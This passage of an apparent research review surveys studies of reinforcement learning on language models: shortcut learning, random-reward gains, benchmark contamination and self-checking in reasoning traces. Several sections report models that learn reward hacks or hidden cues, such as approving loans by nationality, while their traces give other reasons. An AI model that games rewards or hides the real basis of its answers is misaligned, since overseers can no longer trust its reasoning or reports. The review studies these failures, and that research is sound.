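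These results are consistent with the model having learned the rules, but they don't prove it. The trained model scores 94.3%, higher than the three rules combined, so it must have learned something beyond them, whether more shortcuts or some real tracking of beliefs. A stronger test would use new ExploreToM stories in which the rules give wrong answers.

The remedy was to train on data that had passed the audit, such as OpenToM. Reinforcement learning with reasoning on that dataset raised accuracy from 46.4% to 89.1% and the judge's score for logic from 4.2 to 8.3. The gains carried over to other datasets, with accuracy rising by about 3 points to 70.4% on ToMATO and by 9 points to 71.0% on ExploreToM. The same kind of training can therefore make traces much better or much worse, depending on the data.

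This kind of audit can only find rules that a person or model thinks of, so Zhong and colleagues also made small edits to the OpenToM stories that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". The edits lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 81.2% after reinforcement learning and from 83.1% to 66.0% after supervised fine-tuning. They attributed most of the remaining errors after reinforcement learning to edits that left the right answer ambiguous.

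### Whether the trace states the cue

Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's trace reveals that it has learned to rely on a cue. Their study, *Do models say what they learn?*, which they describe as preliminary, used loan applications that gave each person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The reward favoured approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to explain its reasoning before assessing whether the applicant was likely to repay.

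After about 150 training steps, the model had learned the rule. Its decisions followed nationality in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but it never gave nationality as a reason in its traces. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of cases, compared with 42.8% before training, usually while summarizing the application.

The traces also changed in their assessment of identical finances. Arditi and colleagues compared two applications that differed only in nationality, each from a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. In the Canadian's trace, the shortfall was "a minor concern", but the American's trace included the conclusion that "the risk of default is relatively high".

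They then tested whether the recommendation depended on the trace. They took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, left the trace unchanged, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nearly all of them would have changed if the model had ignored the trace and used only the application. The recommendation therefore mostly depends on the trace, even though the trace misstates the reason for it.

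Readers questioned how much this shows. One pointed out that the traces tend to end with a verdict such as "likely to repay the loan on time", so the frozen text almost contains the recommendation. Another argued that nationality determines the recommendation before the model writes anything, and that the trace is a convenient record that further training might make unnecessary. In response, Arditi and colleagues let the model add to the frozen trace, and 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the trace and let the model rewrite it, only about 37% stayed the same. So the model can move back towards the rule if it has room to write more.

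Arditi and colleagues also trained models on other rules, based on attributes such as gender, age and occupation. Training changed how often the traces cited the attribute, but usually only slightly. Citations tended to become more common if responses containing them had more often been right before training, and less common if those responses had more often been wrong. This is expected from GRPO, which reinforces whatever text accompanies rewarded answers. It can't reinforce a statement that the model never makes, and a chat model trained to avoid discrimination may never give nationality as a reason for refusing a loan.

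This suggests a remedy: teach the model to acknowledge cues before reinforcement learning starts. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried it with Llama 3.1 8B and multiple-choice questions. Their cues pointed to wrong answers, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favoured option A. They first fine-tuned the model on traces that openly acknowledged the influence of two kinds of cue. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the wrong answers that the cues pointed to, and measured

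undetected cue use = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those whose trace admits it)

For kinds of cue that the preparation had not covered, more than 99% of answers followed the cue after reinforcement learning, with or without the preparation. Without the preparation, 11% of the traces contained an acknowledgment of this, so undetected use of the cue was about 88%. With the preparation, 94% of the traces contained one, and undetected use was 6%.

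Teaching the model beforehand to ignore the cues backfired. It learned to follow them anyway once doing so earned rewards, and undetected use reached 99%. The successful preparation did not stop the model from using the shortcut either, but it made the shortcut visible to a reader of the trace. All the cues were hints in multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain whether a model would also admit to using a less obvious regularity in its training data.

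### From planted cues to ordinary training

Researchers can establish cause and effect with planted cues because they can change the cue and keep everything else the same. The experiments above show that an outcome reward can make a model depend on an irrelevant feature, and that this dependence may not appear in its trace. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

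One reason is that the planted cues were unusually reliable. The loan rule was right every time, and the tool cue had little effect once its reliability fell to 70%. In ordinary word problems, a word such as "altogether" indicates addition only some of the time. Also, nothing else in the loan application predicted the reward, so the model had no better option. The loan experiment is good evidence about whether a model states what it has learned in its traces, but it can't show that a model would choose a shortcut over a sound method that also worked.

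Some planted shortcuts are hard to get a model to use at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the research group had expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating over from one problem to the next. In its supervised fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily.

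*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied a naturally occurring flaw. MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. Zhang trained pairs of models on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one model in each pair with the original tests and the other with a separate set of about 105 tests per task. After 400 steps, their scores on new tasks differed by only 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

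Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that about 48% were genuinely wrong. But the share of wrong programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

A likely reason is that the mistakes had little in common. The 55 wrong programs in the largest group were all different. A mistake that passes a weak test on one task is useless on the next, whereas a planted cue works the same way on every problem. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn a pattern that these did not.

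## Training with random or wrong rewards

Even a faulty verifier usually rewards right answers more often than wrong ones. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed that connection altogether and found that a popular model still improved almost as much as it did with correct rewards. (*DeepSeekMath* has a different first author with the same surname.)

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the rule for assigning rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

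| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer experiment used only the training problems on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. This can still reward mostly correct reasoning. For example, if the rewarded answer to the pens problem were 398, the model would have to do most of the multiplication correctly to reach it.

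The gains from coin-toss rewards are harder to explain. They appeared when the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or even 0.001, and only a chance of zero left the model unchanged. The gains can't be explained by most of the model's answers being right, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean and so penalizes unrewarded answers. If most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalized ones are too, and the two effects cancel on average.

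Other model families mostly did not benefit from random or wrong rewards. OLMo2-7B, a model with public training data, improved markedly only with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved with informative rewards, but random and wrong ones left it no better or made it worse.

### How clipping can favour likely text

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping rule. The algorithm used each batch of responses for eight updates in these experiments. After the first update, the model differs from the version that wrote the responses, so GRPO tracks a ratio for each token:

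R = (probability now) / (probability when the model wrote the response)

Let R be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With a clip of 0.2, random upward and downward pushes on the token's probability cancel on average while R is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, rewarded responses stop pushing the probability up, so only the downward pushes from penalized responses remain. The reverse happens below 0.8. Clipping therefore pulls the token back towards its old probability when R leaves this range.

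This pull is weaker for likely tokens. The upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it from rising. A token at 0.01 hits its limit at 0.012. Over many batches, the model should therefore do more of what it already tended to do, whether or not that is correct.

To test this, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, either by removing it from the formula or by making only one update per batch, which keeps R at 1. On average over several runs, the gain disappeared. But some runs with clipping removed from the formula still reached high accuracy, and the runs with one update per batch had only an eighth as many updates in which to improve.

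Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with RLoo and REBEL, two algorithms that do not clip. With random rewards, the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed flat under RLoo and REBEL, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. On a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO came to favour whichever was more likely at the start. This supports the idea that GRPO is biased towards behaviour that is already likely, although the algorithms differ in other ways, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The GRPO runs also suggest that the bias can lower performance as easily as raise it.

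Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping provides a learning signal. They derive an upper bound on its contribution under random rewards and conclude that it can't directly improve performance. In their account, clipping lowers the model's entropy, making its responses less varied. They also find that lower entropy alone does not guarantee higher accuracy. Clipping may therefore explain why a model concentrates on fewer responses, but accuracy improves only if those responses tend to be correct.

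### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math has one such habit, which they call code reasoning. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short Python program followed by its supposed output, 10.816653826391969. It could not run the program, so it predicted the output one token at a time. Both the output and the final answer, 3√13, were correct.

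Before training, 65% of the model's responses to MATH-500 contained code. These were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. The share with code rose to around 90% or more with each of the uninformative rewards, and to as much as 95.6% with random ones. If both kinds of response had kept their original accuracy, the shift to 95.6% would have raised overall accuracy to

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% = 59.5%

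That is a gain of about 10 points, roughly half of the 21.4 points. The estimate is crude because the model may have used code mainly on problems suited to code.

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of using code more directly, without any training. They forced each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%.

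Code explains only part of the improvement. The box reward no longer improved the model when responses containing the word "python" earned nothing, but the same change to the wrong-answer reward left the gain on MATH-500 intact. A reward for avoiding heavy repetition also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models, so training seems able to strengthen several useful habits without any information about the right answers.

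This kind of gain need not be shallow, because writing a calculation as a program and working out its result is a real method, even if the model already had it. But a model could also write plausible code to fit an answer it has memorized.

### Evidence that the model had seen the test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that this is the main source of the gains. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the continuation reproduced the rest of the problem exactly and whether it contained the right answer.

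| Model | Test set | Rest of problem reproduced | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench problems are from a version dated May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out. In one MATH-500 example, the related model Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. The model could hardly have done this without having seen the problem. The test is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not show that recall caused the gain from random rewards.

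To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. One of them is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which equals about 8586.000365. Models rarely get every decimal right, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the right one. The original formula adds a small constant to |b| to avoid division by zero. An answer of 8586 would earn almost 1, and 8585 would earn about 0.5.

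In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, separately for five-step and ten-step problems. With the correct reward, performance rose steadily and passed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave unstable results and at most marginal gains, which shrank as the problems became longer. An inverted reward, which rewarded any wrong answer, made performance collapse.

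The result fits both contamination and the clipping account. Wu and colleagues point out that tokens in the ten-step problems typically have a probability of about 0.5. Clipping limits such a token to 0.6, but it leaves a token at 0.9 free to rise because that token's limit is above 1. Random rewards might therefore fail on these problems even if Qwen had never seen MATH-500. The comparison between rewards is also uneven, because the correct reward gave partial credit while the random one was all or nothing.

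Results on AIME fit the contamination account better. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could reproduce the rest for 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but for none of the 2025 problems. But each year has only 30 problems, so these numbers are noisy.

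Other results are difficult to explain by contamination alone. When given part of each of Minerva's 272 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of only one. Yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Minerva and MATH-500 as the benchmarks on which spurious rewards changed the model's performance most. Shao and colleagues report that the model remains accurate when the numbers in benchmark problems change, which it could not do by simply recalling answers. Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen-family model trained for reasoning. Contamination probably increases Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but random rewards can improve performance without it.

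### A proposed recall circuit

Yan and colleagues looked for recall inside the network. They began with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong rewards, its perplexity on the answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. Both perplexities rose in Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues take the pattern in Qwen as a sign that training strengthened a direct route from the problem to a memorized answer.

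To find where this happens, Yan and colleagues used activation patching, which copies what one part of a model computes into the same place in another model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. The researchers patched these parts from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy the base model recovered. If it recovers a lot, the copied part carries a signal that can lead to the right answer.

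Patching the MLPs restored much more accuracy than patching attention. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20, which they call the functional anchor, trigger retrieval of the stored answer. In their account, the layers from 21 onward are structural adapters that transform the model's internal state to accommodate the retrieval signal.

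They used a second test to help choose these layers. They replaced some of each MLP's weights with their average or with random numbers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For two of the three sets of weights, the effect peaked around layers 21 and 22. They also report being able to raise or lower performance on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening particular MLP neurons in the circuit.

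Recovery was also high in layers before 18, so the patching results single out layers 18 to 20 less clearly than the name "anchor" suggests. The drop in recovery at layer 21 may just mean that the base model's remaining layers can't use the trained model's altered signals. Yan and colleagues explain the drop in much the same way.

A bigger difficulty is that the paper counts a problem as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem that the model learned to solve by switching to code would also meet this definition. The circuit may therefore be involved in whatever training improved, including real calculation.

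The comparison with Llama, where patching recovered very little, doesn't resolve this, because random and wrong rewards had barely helped Llama and there was little improvement for a patch to recover. LiveMathBench is a better control. Training made the model better at completing truncated versions of the newly solved problems on MATH-500, but not on LiveMathBench. The model's small gain on LiveMathBench came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which Yan and colleagues attribute to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

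This result and the partial-prompt test make it likely that recall contributes to the gain on MATH-500, but they don't establish that the model memorized the newly solved problems instead of reasoning about them. A good further test would patch the same layers on fresh problems that the model had newly learned to solve. If that also restored the right answers, the circuit would not be specific to recall.

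### Model strength and reachability

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on contamination. A stronger model writes fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them. In a group of 16, a model that is right three-quarters of the time writes about four wrong responses, and a fair coin flip rewards about two of them. A model that is right a quarter of the time writes about twelve, of which about six are rewarded. The researchers argue that stronger models therefore suffer less damage and are more likely to improve. By itself, though, this explains limited harm more easily than it explains a gain of 20 points.

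Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether response quality was enough to explain the difference between models. They took two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-1124-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in "mid-training", a later stage with more carefully chosen data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to synthetic school-level arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets, using the same responses and random rewards for each checkpoint. They ran each combination 16 times.

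| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set, so the gains must depend on the model being trained as well as on the responses and rewards.

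The 80% comes from the best of 16 runs and is far from typical. The mean gain across those runs was only 4.5 points. The best run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The mean gain of 13.7 points comes from the other set of responses, where the best run reached 57%. Improvement was more widespread there, with the other 15 runs gaining about 12 points on average. Identifying the best run also requires knowing the right answers, even though the training did not use them.

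Mao and colleagues define a checkpoint's reachability as the highest expected performance that a set of allowed training methods can reach from it within a fixed budget. Random-reward training gives a lower bound on reachability when the allowed methods use no information about correctness. The definition is useful for comparing checkpoints, but it does not describe what changes inside them.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve. A later mid-training checkpoint still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems when the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, the checkpoint stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model saw no real problems in this training, so it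 cannot have improved by recalling them or practising on them. Mao and colleagues accept that it may simply be learning a more reliable way to produce answers it could already find.

The effect also varies between runs and checkpoints. In a separate experiment in which the checkpoints wrote new responses throughout training, random rewards raised the early mid-training checkpoint's score by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because of four of its eight runs. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 for only three. This variation may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards in OLMo.

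### Understated baselines

Some of the gain may exist only because the original model scored lower than it could have. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared their starting scores with those in Qwen's official releases and in a standardized evaluation. They found that the starting scores in most of the papers were much too low, and that in several cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. They argue that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could achieve the same improvement without training. They acknowledge that the comparison is not always fair, because some of the official scores came from prompts that included worked examples.

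Prompt experiments by Shao and colleagues support this criticism. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with its default prompt, and 61.6% and 63.2% with two prompts from other research groups. It scored 68.8% when the prompt was a passage of "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as placeholder text. Training with random rewards brought the score to 70.8%, only 2.0 points higher than with the placeholder prompt. Training with correct rewards brought it to 78.5%, 9.7 points higher than with that prompt.

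Other random passages did not always help, so the placeholder text is not a typical baseline. The share of answers that the grader could read rose from 78.9% to 84.1%, far less than the rise in accuracy, so readability alone does not explain the improvement. The model seems to have already had much better ways of responding, and a change of prompt was enough to elicit them.

Wu and colleagues found something similar with the chat template, the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation. Qwen's base models, which had not been trained on such conversations, were much less accurate with the template. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning was a recovery of the accuracy the models already had without it.

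### What a gain from random rewards implies

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right. Any improvement it produces must come from what the model already knows, from information in the prompts, or from how the training algorithm acts on them. Training with correct rewards uses the same model, prompts and algorithm, so it can cause the same changes. A 20-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with correct rewards is therefore not evidence by itself that the model learned from being told which answers were right.

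The two kinds of training can improve accuracy in different ways, so the 7.7 points left after subtracting 21.4 from 29.1 don't measure how much the model really learned. Shao and colleagues found that with correct rewards, the model's use of code first rose, then fell as it became better at reasoning in words. Correct rewards also improved the model when responses containing Python earned nothing.

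A gain from correct rewards is more informative when random rewards produce little improvement. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 from the end of its pretraining and found a mean gain of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones, so most of the gain with correct rewards must have depended on feedback about the answers. As with any outcome reward, the model's reasoning may still be unsound.

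The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and using random or wrong rewards as a control. The control needs repeated runs because the results vary so much, and the untrained model needs a good prompt. This matters for much of the evidence on faulty verifiers because almost all the training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used Qwen models. Some of those models' apparent tolerance of faulty rewards may have come from improvements that did not require correct rewards.

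## Reading the traces: how often self-checks change an answer

If self-checks catch errors, some traces should contain a wrong answer, then a check, then the right answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted how often this happens in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Some of the models were trained by reinforcement learning and others on a stronger model's traces.

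A second language model read each trace line by line and listed the candidate answers, which are the answers a model reaches before it commits to a final one. A program then marked each candidate right or wrong and compared it with the next. In the pens problem, where the answer is 408, the possible transitions would look like this:

| Transition | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 408, then 408 | Confirmatory |
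| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 398, then 398 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to right | 398, then 408 | Corrective |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 398, then 41 | Neither |
| Right to wrong | 408, then 398 | Neither |

More than 90% of the transitions were confirmatory, and usually under 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones. The models tended to check more on easier problems. Mistral's Magistral Small gave an average of 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 but only about 4 on the harder AIME problems.

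### How many wrong answers get repaired

The share of corrective transitions understates how useful the checks are, partly because the second model had instructions to list an answer every time it appeared, even as a restatement. A trace that corrects 398 to 408 and then repeats 408 four times contributes one corrective transition and four confirmatory ones.

The other reason is that most first answers are right, and a check can't correct a right answer. If 80% of first answers are right and checks repair a tenth of the wrong ones, only 2% of cases are corrective. Even perfect checks would bring this to only 20%. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model repairs:

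net repair rate = (final accuracy − first-answer accuracy) / (100% − first-answer accuracy)

The rate is "net" because right answers that the model spoils count against it. Kang and colleagues don't report this rate, but it follows from their accuracy figures. Averaged over the five problem sets, it ranges from about 7% to 19% across the eight models. It varies much more between problem sets, as these figures for two of the models show:

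| Problem set | Qwen3-8B, first → final | Net repair rate | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first → final | Net repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |
| AMC | 91.6% → 92.8% | 14% | 96.4% → 95.8% | −17% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% |

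On MATH-500, both models seem to correct two-thirds of their wrong first answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-checks do nothing. On AIME, which is harder, they correct very few. This is probably because errors on easier problems are often slips that checking can catch, while errors on hard problems more often come from not knowing how to solve them.

The MATH-500 figures are probably too high, though. When people reviewed 426 of the extracted candidates, they accepted 94%, so about 6% may be extraction errors. Only 5% to 8% of these two models' first candidates on MATH-500 were wrong, so many of those wrong candidates could be intermediate results that the second model mistook for answers. The trace would then appear to correct an answer that the model never gave. The net gain also comes from only 16 problems for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 26 for Qwen3-8B.

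Kang and colleagues also tested what happens without the text after the first candidate answer. They trained a small model to detect that answer and stopped Qwen3-8B there. The traces became 29.9% shorter. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the share of wrong answers rose by about a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results. It sorts the steps of reasoning traces into seventeen kinds and looks separately at the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ made after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Most of these checks repeated the earlier reasoning without looking for the cause of a possible error.

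They then took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model, with examples, to ask what had caused the error, what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and how to change its approach. The models corrected 43 of the 62, or 69%.

This suggests that the models could often have found the right answer, but it doesn't show that better reflection was the reason. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with simply asking the model to try again, which would also have corrected some of the answers. All 62 answers were wrong before the prompt was given, so its suggestion of an error was always correct. In normal use, the prompt would also follow right answers, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those the model would abandon.

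Newer models may check themselves better. Chen and colleagues added a later model, MiniMax-M2, to their analysis and found that its self-monitoring was more common in traces with right answers than in those with wrong ones, unlike in the older models. MiniMax-M2 still rarely looked for the causes of its errors.

### Why training on checks improves first answers

Models improve when they learn from traces full of self-checks, which is puzzling if those checks rarely change an answer. Kang and colleagues investigated this with supervised fine-tuning. They selected traces that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times, then cut them at each of the first six candidate answers. The model that had written each trace then continued from the cut to a final answer. The six resulting datasets had 28 million tokens each, so those with longer traces covered fewer problems.

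Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset. When the training traces came from Qwen3-8B, cutting them at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised average accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and later repairs for 0.3. When the traces came from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which repairs contributed 1.15. The researchers suggest that the extra text shows the model several ways to solve the same problem.

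The design partly explains why repairs contributed little. The cuts came at correct answers, so the extra text mostly showed a model confirming those answers and gave few examples of how to recover from a wrong one.

A second experiment dealt with this objection. For each of about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed right answers. They trained models on the two kinds mixed in five proportions, from no corrective traces to all corrective. The mix made no consistent difference to accuracy. The chance that a right candidate would directly follow a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, so imitating corrections did not teach these models to correct themselves.

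The most relevant comparison for RLVR is between models before and after reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of the later text grew by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

Better first answers leave fewer errors to repair, so the repair rate rises slightly even if checks add the same number of points. Suppose first-answer accuracy rises from 60% to 67.7%, and checks add 3.0 points before training and 3.1 after. The net repair rate then rises from 7.5% to 9.6%. This is a modest change, and 7.7 of the 7.8 points of improvement in final accuracy came before the first answer.

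### Checks before the first answer

The improvement could still have involved checking. Kang and colleagues start counting at the first candidate answer, so they miss every check before it. Suppose a model calculating 17 × 24 writes 17 × 20 = 320, notices the mistake, changes it to 340 and gets 408. They would count this as a correct first answer. DeepSeek's "aha moment" would not count as a check either, because it came before the model had an answer. Training could have improved this kind of early checking, which would show up as better first answers.

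*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks at checks throughout the trace. The researchers had GPT-5 label the steps in which a model comments on its own reasoning. These often made up about a third of all steps. The study divides them into "rethinks", in which the model changes its approach, and "rechecks", in which it verifies a result it already has. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of the labeled steps, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error.

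A recheck that finds nothing may still be worth doing, since the wrong results aren't identified in advance. If one check in ten finds an error, a long trace with dozens of checks could contain several useful ones. Long and colleagues therefore tried suppressing the rechecks. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of one, they inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking.

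They also tried a selective version. It compared each recheck with 10,000 earlier ones and intervened only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar had been unnecessary. These are the average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | No intervention | All detected rechecks suppressed | Only likely unnecessary ones suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
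| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

Suppressing all detected rechecks lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points and shortened the traces by 11% to 13%. Checking probably contributes more than this, because the inserted sentence did not always stop the check and the method did not suppress rethinks. The selective version kept accuracy about the same and shortened the traces by 8% to 9%. So some rechecks matter, and the kind of calculation being checked is a fair guide to which ones.

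GPT-5 had labelled about 30% of the 10,000 earlier rechecks as necessary, at least twice the share in the main analysis. The two sets came from different problems and GPT-5 labelled them by different procedures, so neither figure is a fixed property of the models.

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler sign of a dispensable check. Checks that merely affirm earlier text tend to open with a fairly low-probability word, such as "Wait". When the researchers resampled from the same point, the model often continued with the problem instead. Blocking "wait" whenever its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19% with almost no loss of accuracy. Many confirmatory checks seem to begin where the model could just as well have continued solving the problem.

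### What sets off a check

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a reasoning model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads the question, and that many of its checks happen because it keeps checking when its reasoned answer differs from this guess. People, by contrast, usually check a calculation because some step looks doubtful.

To find each model's guess, the researchers made it skip its reasoning and answer at once, 64 times per question. Asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess 2. When it reasoned, it reached the correct answer, 3, but then kept checking. The researchers split each test's questions in half by how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer. In the main results, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap.

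In the detailed results that Dang and colleagues present, the models took about equally long to reach their first answer whether the gap was large or small, and the extra length came after that answer. This makes it less likely that harder questions explain both the bad guesses and the long traces.

They then tested for cause and effect in two experiments with a 14-billion-parameter model. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer in its trace. The rest of the trace became 31% to 53% shorter, while accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose on the harder tests. The rise on AIME 2025, from 36.7% to 46.7%, amounts to only three problems. These results fit the account, but a model without the question also has less to check its answer against, so it might stop sooner whatever its first guess was.

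In the other experiment, Dang and colleagues changed the guess itself by fine-tuning the model on false statements about the letter counts in particular words, then asked about the same words. The traces averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on false statements about other words. For words the model had tended to guess wrongly, training on true statements about them shortened the traces to 412 tokens, compared with 601 after training on other words. This is better evidence that a conflicting guess causes extra checking, although it covers only letter counting.

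These rough guesses were often too inaccurate to be useful for catching mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right for only 3.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, while its reasoned answers were right for 76.7%. A conflict with such a guess is almost no evidence that the reasoned answer is wrong, which may help explain why so many of the resulting checks find no error. Dang and colleagues also found that models attend more to the question just before they write "Wait", which may be how the guess regains its influence.

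### Right answers with a gap in the argument

Counting transitions shows whether an answer changed, but not whether the model did the checking it describes. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for traces that reach the right answer through a step that doesn't justify that answer. They used 215 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and left out problems whose answers were easy to guess.

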